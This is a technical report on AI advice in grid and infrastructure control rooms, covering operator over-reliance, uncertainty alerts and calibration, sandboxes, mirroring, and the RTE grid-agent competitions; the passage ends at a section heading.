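# AI-Assisted Control Interfaces for Human Operators: Uncertainty Alerts, Exploration Sandboxes and Feedback on Personal Decision Patterns

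## What goes wrong when operators rely on AI recommendations?

AI-assisted control interfaces are the screens and tools through which operators receive advice from artificial intelligence. An operator is a person who monitors and controls a technical system in real time, such as a grid dispatcher, train dispatcher, air traffic controller or chemical plant panel operator. A recommendation is an action that the AI system proposes and that the operator may accept, change or reject.

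This report covers three of the additions to these interfaces that researchers have suggested to help operators choose well. An uncertainty alert notifies the operator when the AI's confidence in its advice falls below a set level. An exploration sandbox is a simulated copy of the grid, railway or airspace where operators can try out actions and see how the AI behaves without affecting the real system. Mirroring shows operators patterns in their own behaviour, such as taking more risk late in a night shift.

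Electricity companies already use AI, though mostly outside live control. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it to rank maintenance work and forecast demand, and that inconsistent or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. A few tools have reached the control room. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes one of the first, a program called GridOptions at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany.

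### A congested power line

Grid engineers call a high-voltage line congested when it carries more current than its rating allows. The current heats the metal and makes it expand, and if the overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects the line automatically. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers also count a line as congested if it would overload after the loss of one other element of the grid, so an operator may have to act while every meter still shows a safe value.

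*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses congestion as its power-grid case and lists the remedies. The operator can change connections at a substation so that power takes another path, order some power plants to produce more and others less (redispatch), limit consumption, or draw on batteries. Engineers today search for a remedy largely by hand, guided by experience, and check each idea in a simulator. The paper describes an AI assistant that does much of this searching and proposes an action. LF Energy, an open-source organisation for energy software, offers a toolkit for this called AINETUS. Its agents learn by trial and error and are currently used mainly to propose substation switching and redispatch against congestion.

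An operator can run out of time to act on an AI recommendation while still checking it, because an action must start early enough to take effect before the deadline. Suppose protection equipment will disconnect a line at 14:20. If switching at the substation takes three minutes, the operator must decide on it by 14:17. If redispatch takes fifteen minutes, the operator must decide on it by 14:05. A recommendation that arrives at 14:03 leaves two minutes to judge the redispatch and fourteen to judge the switching. Still checking the redispatch at 14:06 has the same result as rejecting it.

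How much the operator can know also depends on how close the decision is to real time. Koster and colleagues spent two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. A day ahead, the operators had plenty of time, but the weather forecasts diverged and nobody could be sure where congestion would appear. Close to real time, they could see the problem clearly but had little time to respond. Day-ahead advice can therefore fail because the forecast behind it is wrong, while real-time advice can fail because nobody had time to examine it properly.

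Other networks have the same structure but different stakes. A train dispatcher who reroutes traffic around a breakdown may also have only minutes to decide, but railway signalling works independently of the rescheduling system, so a bad recommendation causes delays without creating a collision risk. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, and a poor decision can leave one controller with too many aircraft to watch.

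### Over-reliance, under-reliance and situation awareness

Operators over-rely on AI when they follow its advice even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. Mussi and colleagues write mainly about the attitudes behind these behaviours, overtrust and undertrust. In their grid example, an operator who trusts the recommendations too much fails to intervene manually on a congested line, and the failure cascades into a widespread outage.

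Over-reliance and under-reliance trade off against each other, and the share of recommendations an operator accepts is a poor measure of either. If an assistant makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right, an operator who accepts them all over-relies ten times and never under-relies. A more sceptical operator who rejects five of the bad recommendations and ten of the good ones over-relies five times and under-relies ten times. The sceptic judges 85 recommendations correctly, compared with the first operator's 90, but may still be the better operator, because one missed cascading failure can do more harm than many unnecessary redispatches.

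Counting these errors requires knowing which advice was right. The experimenter knows this in a laboratory, but on a real grid several remedies may clear the same overload at different costs and risks, and "wrong" advice may only be more expensive than the best option.

An operator's ability to spot bad advice depends on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995. At the first level, perception, the operator sees that the line is at 104% of its limit and that a breaker nearby is open. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that maintenance has taken the usual path out of service and that wind power from the coast is now flowing through this line instead. At the third, projection, the operator foresees that the wind will pick up within the hour and that the next line east will overload if this one fails. An operator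 with only the first level can confirm that the AI is reacting to a real overload, but needs the third to judge whether the proposed switching will still hold in an hour.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that engineers automate a task partly to depend less on people, but leave the remaining operator with a harder job. The operator must understand both the task and the machine, and must take over when the machine fails, without the daily practice that once maintained those skills. Automation also reduces the workload in quiet hours but increases it in a crisis. People also find it hard to stay vigilant while watching a machine that nearly always works.

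In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that the problems of automation also apply to AI, and that AI makes some of them worse. People who monitor a process instead of running it lose situation awareness and fall "out of the loop". Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. She lists power grid operations and oil drilling among the fields where similar failures contributed to major accidents. Endsley drew on thirty years of such research to formulate what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed.

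An AI system that learned from data has no readable list of rules, so operators have to learn how it behaves from experience, and retraining can make what they learned out of date without their knowing. They also cannot count on noticing when they have lost track. Endsley's earlier meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's situation awareness correlated very poorly with how good they believed it to be. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that the driving automation improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported over-relying on it. This matters for interface design because people usually guard against mistakes by slowing down and looking harder when unsure, and they will not do this if they do not know they should be unsure.

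A recommendation also changes how people look at the evidence. According to Endsley, they tend to anchor on the AI's proposal and then look for information that supports or contradicts it. An operator who reads "switch at substation A" studies substation A and may never consider whether a small redispatch two hundred kilometres away would be safer.

One of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, is out of date. She made the point in 2023, citing that year's chatbots, and systems have improved enormously since. Her other points do not depend on AI being weak. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, start from the premise that the better an AI performs, the harder its remaining errors are for a person to recognise.

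Much of the evidence about people falling out of the loop comes from pilots and drivers, who watch while the automation acts by itself. A grid operator who receives recommendations still has to decide and act, which probably helps them stay attentive for longer. Anchoring and skill loss should carry over to grid operators more directly, since both can affect someone who approves every action by hand.

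In *The supportive AI framework*, Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) argue that a person who must accept or reject an AI's recommendation faces an impossible task, because the recommendation takes into account far more data and factors than any human can consider.

That argument seems too strong for some of what a grid operator has to check. Finding a good remedy among thousands of switching combinations is hard, but operators routinely test a proposed remedy in a simulator, which shows whether the overload disappears. The argument is stronger for questions a simulator cannot settle, such as whether the forecast behind the advice is sound, or whether the AI has missed a storm, a protest near a substation, or a better option. An operator with two minutes may not have time even to run the simulation.

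### The Supportive AI Framework

Wäfler and colleagues developed their alternative in AI4REALNET, a project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management funded by the European Union and Switzerland. In their Supportive AI Framework, they start from the operator's thinking and ask how AI could help people understand a situation, decide, learn, stay motivated and place their trust well. Explaining a recommendation is only one way to do this. In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) compare an AI that only supplies solutions to a teacher who tells students the answer to a hard mathematics problem, so that they don't learn how to solve the next one.

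The framework has four modes of support. The examples in the table come from Hamouche and colleagues.

| Mode | What the AI does | Example in network control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Gives information or explanations | Marks bottlenecks as they emerge |
| Exploration | Lets the operator investigate and test options | Simulates decision A against decision B and shows the effects |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to reflect | Encourages the operator to turn observed patterns into if-then rules |
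| Mirroring | Reflects the operator's own behaviour back | Shows how optimistic or pessimistic the operator's predictions have been |

"Animation" here means prompting a person to think. The list varies slightly between papers. Mussi and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the framework, list explanation instead of transparency and add intuitive interface design as a fifth form.

Sandboxes belong to exploration, and feedback on personal decision patterns is mirroring by definition. Uncertainty alerts are harder to place. Hamouche and colleagues label early warnings as both transparency and animation, but their warnings concern the network, such as a pattern of flows that usually comes before an overload, while an uncertainty alert concerns the AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest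 match, earlier work by Marot and colleagues on a grid assistant that sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. Such an alarm shows a limit of the AI and gives the operator a reason to stop and think, so the same two labels fit.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also say these tools are meant to give operators better mental models, the working pictures that people use to predict how something will behave. They list four: models of the network, of the AI's capabilities and limits, of how colleagues' decisions interlock, and of oneself. Testing the assistant in a sandbox can improve the first two. Mirroring serves the last, which ordinary control-room software does not address.

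All of this is a proposal. Wäfler and colleagues call their framework conceptual, Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the same word in their title, and Hamouche and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and its lists of functions as a structuring aid. They derived those functions by crossing Endsley's three levels, plus decision-making, with a four-phase theory of learning from experience (have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea, try the idea out). Hamouche and colleagues did not have operators use the functions, and they leave proof of concept to later studies. They also state as an assumption that an AI that solves problems and makes suggestions does not systematically help people learn. They reason, citing Endsley among others, that people normally neither understand AI suggestions for complex problems nor engage with the explanations.

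Transparency is the oldest of the four ideas, and researchers read the evidence on it differently. Endsley points to two large meta-analyses in which it improved situation awareness and trust and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. Two years later, Mussi and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how more AI transparency affects response time, workload and situation awareness. The difference may depend partly on how much time people have. Endsley warns that someone making real-time decisions cannot study a complex explanation, and prefers displays that show the AI's current state and confidence at a glance.

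### A role that no one can perform

Zinsli and colleagues, from the same Swiss group as the framework, raise an objection that applies to every interface feature, including their own. They argue that good interface design cannot make up for giving people a job they cannot do. One such job, they say, is supervising an AI that processes more data than a human can and uses a model the human does not understand. They propose working in three steps, defining the human's role before designing the screens.

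The first step is to study how people actually do the work. A team of domain experts, human-factors specialists and AI experts observes and interviews experienced staff, then lists every subtask, the knowledge it requires and how people acquire that knowledge.

In the second step, the team proposes AI functions for each subtask, separates those that support a person from those that replace one, and writes down what the human would still do. It then rates this remaining role as low, medium or high on two criteria. The first, knowledge, is how regularly the person still uses the expertise the subtask needs. The second, learning, is whether the person still gains concrete experience, reflects on it and can test new ideas in practice. If the role rates poorly, the team changes the AI functions and rates it again. Interface design begins only in the third step, with storyboards that the team refines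 in workshops.

The example is an invented heating and ventilation company that wants AI to help prepare quotations. In the first draft of the storyboard, the AI analyses the building data and generates the system requirements, and the employee validates them. But an employee who no longer analyses buildings may stop acquiring the understanding needed to validate the requirements, and will also be less able to plan the systems, which depends on the same understanding. In the final storyboard, the employee analyses the data without AI. The employee then proposes systems and states hypotheses about how each would perform, and the AI lists evidence for and against those hypotheses, an approach known as Evaluative AI.

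GridOptions applies a related idea to congestion. It shows the evidence for and against a range of remedies up to a day ahead and leaves the choice to the operator. Koster and colleagues and Leyli-abadi and colleagues both credit this format with reducing over-reliance and under-reliance. Jan Viebahn of TenneT helped develop the tool and co-wrote both papers, so the two statements are not independent. Koster and colleagues also note that information flows only from the tool to the operator, who cannot yet refine a proposal interactively.

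The three-step method is still under evaluation, and a quotation for a ventilation system has no deadline for a decision. The knowledge and learning criteria can show that a role will erode someone's skill over the years, but they do not measure whether a person can judge a recommendation in three minutes. Zinsli and colleagues allow teams to add their own criteria, and a team designing for a control room would need one for the time available to decide.

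Suppose the operator handling the congested line has chosen the switching action, and at 14:12 an alert warns that the AI's confidence in that action has dropped. The deadline for choosing redispatch passed seven minutes ago, so the operator must quickly find another remedy by hand, after a year in which the AI did nearly all the searching. Improving the alert's wording or making its colour brighter would not help much, but dividing the work differently might. For example, operators could draft their own remedies on ordinary days and have the AI test them, so that they stay in practice.

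## How does a system decide when to warn that its advice may be wrong?

An AI assistant can display its confidence beside every recommendation, or it can interrupt the operator only when its confidence is low. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) calls the constant display passive and the interruption active. An uncertainty alert is an interruption, so its designers need both an estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong and a rule for when that chance is high enough to disturb a busy operator.

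### Noise in the world and gaps in the model

Suppose an assistant recommends a switching action because it forecasts 600 MW of coastal wind power an hour from now. Its training data may include thousands of similar evenings when wind power ranged from 500 to 700 MW after such a forecast. Researchers call this spread aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise in the world, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

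Suppose a storm has taken two lines out of service and left the grid in a state that never occurred in the training data. The assistant still produces a recommendation, but nobody knows how good it is likely to be. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and would shrink with more data on such storms.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An operator who faces a noisy wind forecast can look for an action that works at both 500 and 700 MW, or keep a power plant on standby. After the storm, the assistant's other suggestions are as doubtful as its first, so the operator has good reason to search for a remedy by hand. An alert that reads only "low confidence" leaves the operator to guess which kind of uncertainty is present.

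### Ensembles, evidential networks and failure prediction

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. If five models forecast a line's loading at 96, 97, 97, 97 and 98% of its limit, the training data was probably sufficient to determine the answer. Forecasts of 82, 95, 97, 108 and 121% mean that it was not. The spread is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, though models that learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same direction.

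*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a tool for people who supervise the refuelling of hydrogen ships. An ensemble of neural networks estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error range typically widens as a case moves away from its training data, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The operator would see a map of predicted concentrations with confidence bounds. The tests used recorded releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because no open dataset exists for the relevant room on a ship.

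An evidential network estimates its own ignorance with a single model. An ordinary neural network that chooses among actions gives each one a probability, and since these must add up to 100%, it can look confident in a situation unlike anything in its training. An evidential network instead outputs an amount of evidence for each action. AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, open-source code from the AI4REALNET project, computes ignorance as

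u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K),

where K is the number of actions and each α is the evidence for one of them. In the usual set-up, every α starts at 1. With four actions and no further evidence, the sum is 4 and u is 1, which means complete ignorance. If the evidence is 37, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 40 and u falls to 0.1. If it is 19, 19, 1 and 1, u is also 0.1, although no action has a probability above 48%. In that last case the network has plenty of relevant experience, and two actions look equally good. An alert that used the highest probability would go off there, while one that used u would not.

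AINETUS trains this network to copy the choices of an existing grid agent, a program that operates a simulated grid. The measure therefore reflects how poorly the copy's training covered a situation. It will stay low if the original agent consistently makes the same mistake in a common situation.

Failure prediction avoids that problem by learning from the agent's own failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three agents through 1,662 simulated weeks, ten times each, and collected about 40,000 failures. They then trained five types of model to predict from the state of the grid whether the agent would survive or fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, distinguished survival from failure in 87% of cases. Half of the cases in their data came shortly before a failure,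 a far higher share than any operator would see.

AINETUS uses both kinds of uncertainty to predict failures an hour ahead. Its program forecasts electricity demand and generation, and uses past errors to estimate how far off the forecast may be. It simulates the grid at that hour with a critical line disconnected and records whether the grid stays stable. A classifier learns from many such trials to predict failure. Two large language models turn the classifier's output into readable rules. One writes the rules, and the other criticises them for false alarms and missed failures. One rule predicts that the agent will fail after the loss of a certain line if the most heavily loaded line is at 74% or more and u is at least 0.79.

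A readable rule can still mislead. In one example in the AINETUS documentation, the code predicts failure when u is at least 0.79, but the automatic English translation gives the condition as 0.79 or less, which would mislead an operator who relied on it. As a safeguard, a separate test script simulates the loss of the line and prints an alert only if the simulation confirms the rule. The documentation gives no accuracy figures for the forecaster.

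### Conformal prediction

A score such as 0.79 does not measure how often the advice fails. Conformal prediction converts a score into a threshold with a known error rate. Its common "split" version needs only a calibration set of past cases that engineers kept out of the training data.

Suppose a system forecasts a line's load as a percentage of its limit. An engineer measures how far off 99 past forecasts were and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 6 percentage points, a new forecast of 97% becomes a range from 91% to 103%. The range extends above the line's limit, so the system cannot rule out an overload and could send an alert.

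The 99 old errors divide the scale into 100 gaps. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. Since 90 of them lie below the threshold, the new error has a 90% chance of falling below it. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model has larger errors and therefore gets wider ranges.

*GridAnchor* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Grids often violate this condition. A new wind farm changes the power flows, and retraining changes the agent that produces the advice. Cases from consecutive five-minute steps also resemble each other, so 99 from one afternoon contain much less information than 99 from different weeks.

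Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose storms make up 5% of cases and the range misses the true value in every one. If it contains the true value in 94.7% of calm cases, the overall rate is still about 90%. The guarantee would be valid, but the operator couldn't rely on the range during storms, when it matters most.

Engineers can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each type of situation. *GridAnchor*, which checks the claims that AI agents in a distribution grid send each other, calibrates by class. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) sets one range for the power outages in each region and another for the total. But each threshold needs its own calibration cases. A 90% target needs at least nine cases to give a finite threshold,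 and some types of storm have occurred fewer than nine times since the system was installed. With exactly nine cases, the threshold is the largest error among them.

### How engineers check calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check it, engineers group past recommendations by confidence and count how many in each group were right. The numbers below are invented.

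| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual rate | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 700 | 665 | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5 points. This average is low even though the least confident group, which would trigger the alerts, is off by 15 points. For an alert system, that group's calibration matters far more than the average.

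That group is also the hardest to check because it is the smallest. With 100 cases, chance typically moves the actual rate by about 5 points, so a 15-point gap is probably real. With ten cases, chance typically moves it by about 16 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

Overconfidence is common and often easy to reduce. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were often more confident than accurate. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out data, removed much of this mismatch. The correction changes the network's confidence scores but not its recommendation, because the answers stay in the same order. Like the conformal threshold, it can fail when conditions change.

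Good calibration is not enough to make a system useful for alerts. If 98% of an assistant's recommendations are right, it can report 98% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated without ever identifying the wrong ones. Flehmig and colleagues describe their hydrogen forecasts as well calibrated, but an operator also needs a forecast's range to be visibly wider when the forecast is poor.

### When is an alert worth the interruption?

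An alert always costs something, because the operator has to stop and look. It helps only if the advice is wrong and the operator then manages to correct it. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, r the chance that the operator corrects it after an alert, L the loss that the correction avoids, and c the cost of the interruption. The expected benefit of an alert is p × r × L, so the system should warn when

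p × r × L > c.

The system should warn when the chance of error, p, exceeds c / (r × L), where c is the harm done by an interruption, r is the share of errors the operator has time to correct, and L is the harm done by a wrong action. Suppose a wrong action would do 100 times as much harm as an interruption. If the operator has time to correct half of all errors, the threshold is 2%. If only a few minutes remain and the operator could correct one error in twenty, the threshold rises to 20%, so a recommendation that warranted a warning earlier may no longer warrant one.

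The methods above all estimate p, but none estimates r, L or c. The value of c also varies, since an interruption does more harm when the operator is already handling two other problems, and p is often high at those times. An estimate of c should include the risk that an alert leads the operator to reject good advice. Over the months, r may fall if operators learn that most alerts are false.

The share of uncertainty alerts that are false depends on how rare errors are. Suppose an assistant makes 200 recommendations and 2% of them, or 4, are wrong. An alert that catches 90% of errors will flag 3.6 of these on average. If it also flags 10% of the 196 good recommendations, that adds 19.6 false alerts. The operator receives about 23 alerts, and on average fewer than 4 of them flag a real error.

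Developers could correctly report a 10% false-alarm rate for this alert because it flags 10% of good recommendations, even though the operator would find that 84% of the alerts are false. To make half of the alerts right while still catching 90% of errors, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.8%.

By the same calculation, most warnings from Lehna and colleagues' model could be false in daily use, despite the 87% they report. Suppose the model recognises 87% of coming failures and 87% of safe situations, and that one situation in a hundred precedes a failure. In 10,000 situations, it would correctly warn of 87 failures and give 1,287 false warnings, so about 6% of its warnings would be right.

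An alert that is usually false may still be worth having. In the example with 200 recommendations, an alert raises the chance of error from 2% to about 16%, and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. If an error does as much harm as 100 interruptions and the operator has an even chance of correcting it, an alert is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2%, and 16% is far above that. But this calculation holds r, the chance of correcting the error, fixed, and nobody knows whether operators would stay attentive with five false alerts for every right one.

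Some developers try to control the share of false alerts directly. *GridAnchor* uses a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false alerts among all the alerts it raises, but the procedure needs a lot of calibration data when errors are rare. With 99 calibration cases, the strongest possible evidence of an error is that a recommendation looks more unusual than all 99, which happens by chance to one good recommendation in a hundred. If there were 196 good recommendations and four wrong ones, about two of the good ones would reach that level.

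### Alarm limits in industry

Refineries and chemical plants have struggled with too many alarms for decades. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion. In 1999, EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. Under this guide, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one per minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset counts as manageable.

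The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, gives similar figures. About 150 alarms per operator per day are very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 are the most an operator can manage. These numbers are rules of thumb from process plants. They cover every alarm that reaches the operator, so alerts about the AI count toward the same totals as alarms about valves, lines and transformers.

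If the 200 recommendations in the example came over a twelve-hour shift, the 23 alerts would arrive at about two an hour and use nearly a third of the acceptable number. That count alone would not overwhelm an operator. But ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, which may be a harder requirement for these alerts to meet. A message saying only that confidence has dropped gives the operator nothing definite to do, so an alert comes closer to the definition if it identifies the line, the doubtful forecast and the latest time for redispatch.

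Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that control room operators can no longer supervise everything on dozens of screens, and that an assistant should show them only what matters for the task at hand. An assistant with its own stream of alerts could easily add to the load it was meant to reduce.

### The 2021 competition

In 2019 RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, started "Learning to run a power network", a competition for AI agents that operate a simulated grid. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the first edition used a small grid and allowed only switching. The two editions of 2020 added larger grids, planned maintenance, redispatch and an opponent that disconnects lines. In 2021 the organisers asked agents to warn when they were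 about to fail, but limited the number of warnings.

The 2021 grid had 36 substations in three areas. Agents had to keep it running through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps, while the opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. They could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and also change the output of power plants. A week ended early if any customers lost power. The final score weighted the cost of operating the grid at 0.7 and the alarms at 0.3.

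The organisers gave each agent an attention budget to represent the operator's limited attention. Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, which recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can therefore send three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours to send another. In the long run it can send about ten a week, roughly 1% of the total number of alarms acceptable under ISA-18.2.

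The budget makes the agent account for the attention its alarms take up, without anyone having to estimate c. An agent that sends a needless alarm on Monday morning may have none left that night, so it should save its alarms for the situations where they are most valuable.

An alarm counts if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Later than that, the organisers reasoned, an operator has no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm is not selective enough. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. For an alarm t minutes ahead, the paper gives the score as

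100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F,

where F is 1 if the alarm names the right area of the grid and 0.67 if it does not. An alarm 20 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal. In the right area it scores 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40, and in the wrong area about 27. A week without any failure scores 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scores −200.

The results in the paper fit this formula only if the fraction is squared, which makes the score fall slowly near the ideal time and faster towards the edges. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, part of the simulator the competition used, has the same squared curve. The alarm 20 minutes ahead in the right area scores 64 on that curve.

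The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents compared as follows.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks completed, of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |

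Xd_silly planned up to four steps ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. SupremaciaChina used simpler rules, which reacted to almost any overload, and added a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment. Xd_silly sent fewer alarms and caught one more failure.

In total, the agents failed seven times without a valid alarm. In six of these cases, the best alarm came exactly ten minutes before the failure, which was too late to score. Marot and colleagues explain that such failures often came right after the opponent disconnected a heavily used high-voltage line. In the seventh case, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then ran out of budget.

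Identifying the right area was harder than getting the time right. If the squared curve is correct, the scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms gave the wrong area. An operator who trusted those eight would have started looking in the wrong part of the grid, with about half an hour left.

Some of the good timing was also luck. In two of the failed weeks, both agents sent their last alarm close to the ideal moment, but Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent another if their budget had allowed it.

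The base-rate problem appears here too. Xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and failed eight times. Most of its alarms were not followed by a blackout. Some of these may have been reasonable warnings of a danger that the agent then escaped, but the score does not distinguish them from needless ones. The score also mixes an agent's ability to avoid blackouts with its ability to warn of them, because an agent earns 100 points for every week it survives, whether or not its alarms made sense.

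In a follow-up experiment, Marot and colleagues tested how well simple rules could decide when to send an alarm. Their first rule sent one whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. They paired it with two agents, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions by simulation, and ran each through 24 scenarios, all of which ended in failure. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of the passive agent's failures and 10 of the active agent's. Adding a check that simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack raised these counts to 21 and 13.

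An overloaded grid is a reliable sign of trouble when nobody is acting on it. But a capable agent resolves many overloads, so a rule based only on the state of the grid raises unnecessary alarms about problems the agent can handle and misses the more complicated ones it can't. As agents improve, good alerts have to depend more on what the particular agent can do.

No human took part in the competition. A formula with a budget for alarms stood in for the operator, and nobody received the alarms. The agents kept operating the grid after sending them, and an alarm never prevented a blackout. In terms of the alert rule, the competition tested estimates of p under a fixed alarm budget and did not measure r. Marot and colleagues write that the results validate their framework for evaluating trust, but the results show only that participants will build agents that warn if warnings earn points. The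 organisers also chose how much of the budget each alarm used, how fast the budget recovered and the ideal of 35 minutes, and they say they may adjust that ideal.

### Later competitions and grid agents

The 2022 edition focused on a grid with 40% wind and solar power and almost no fossil fuel. The 2023 edition brought back warnings, but agents now had to identify the lines whose loss within the next hour they could not handle, rather than predict when they themselves would fail. This is closer to how grid engineers already judge congestion. It also depends much less on luck, because an agent can simulate the loss of a line but cannot know when the opponent will attack.

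The simulator's training code for 2023, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, scores each alert instead of using an attention budget. By default, when the opponent disconnects a line and a blackout follows, an agent gets 2 points if it had sent an alert and loses 10 if it had not. If the grid survives, the agent loses 1 point for a needless alert and gets 1 for having stayed silent. An alert therefore scores 12 points more than silence if a blackout follows, and 2 points less if it does not. If q is the chance of a blackout after the disconnection, alerting has the higher expected score when 12q > 2(1 − q), or when q is above one in seven. This is the alert rule with specific numbers, again chosen by RTE.

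In the 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, alerts counted for 25% of the total score, operating costs for 60% and the use of renewable energy for 15%. Artelys, a company that took part, reports in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its agent came first on the private leaderboard, with an alert score of 61.13 against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The second agent scored slightly higher on operation and much higher on renewables, so Artelys led that ranking because of its alert score. However, Van der Sar and colleagues name a different team as the competition's winner and put Artelys second. Artelys says that improving the interfaces between operators and such agents is probably the most crucial work left before anyone can use the agents in practice.

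Since then, AI4REALNET has turned alerts into components for a control-room interface. In *AINETUS*, a slide presentation from February 2026, Ricardo Bessa lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimation as the platform's alarm functions. He plans to integrate the platform's components on a computer at RTE that April. LF Energy still lists "smart alarm management" as future work.

Other recent research uses similar estimates for different purposes. Mirshekali et al. (2026) forecast transformer overload alarms and estimate both noise in the data and uncertainty from what the model has not learned, but their alarms concern the equipment. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent that learns the range of possible outcomes of an action, not just the average, and uses uncertainty estimates to operate more safely.

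Several grid agents now have automatic checks that stop a bad action before it reaches the grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a check that enforces safety limits while the agent runs, instead of relying on the agent to have learned them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the Grid-Agent system, which tests its proposed remedies in a sandbox and can undo them. *GridAnchor* can also repair an action after detecting a false claim.

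These checks should improve the advice but make the remaining alerts less accurate. Suppose an automatic check removes two of the four wrong recommendations in the earlier example. An alert with the same detection and false-alarm rates would then be right about one time in twelve instead of one in six. Detection would probably also get worse, because the remaining errors would be the ones a simulator cannot reveal.

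## Do uncertainty displays and alerts improve decisions?

A warning about doubtful advice helps only if the operator then decides better. Researchers measure trust in the AI by asking people how likely it is to be right and comparing their answers with how often it is actually right. They measure reliance by counting how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, and decision quality by counting how many final choices are correct.

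These measures can diverge. Suppose a dispatcher sees that an assistant's confidence has dropped to 55%, correctly judges its advice to be unreliable and rejects it, but then picks a worse remedy. The dispatcher's trust and reliance both followed the AI's accuracy, but the grid is worse off than if the dispatcher had taken the advice.

### Confidence scores

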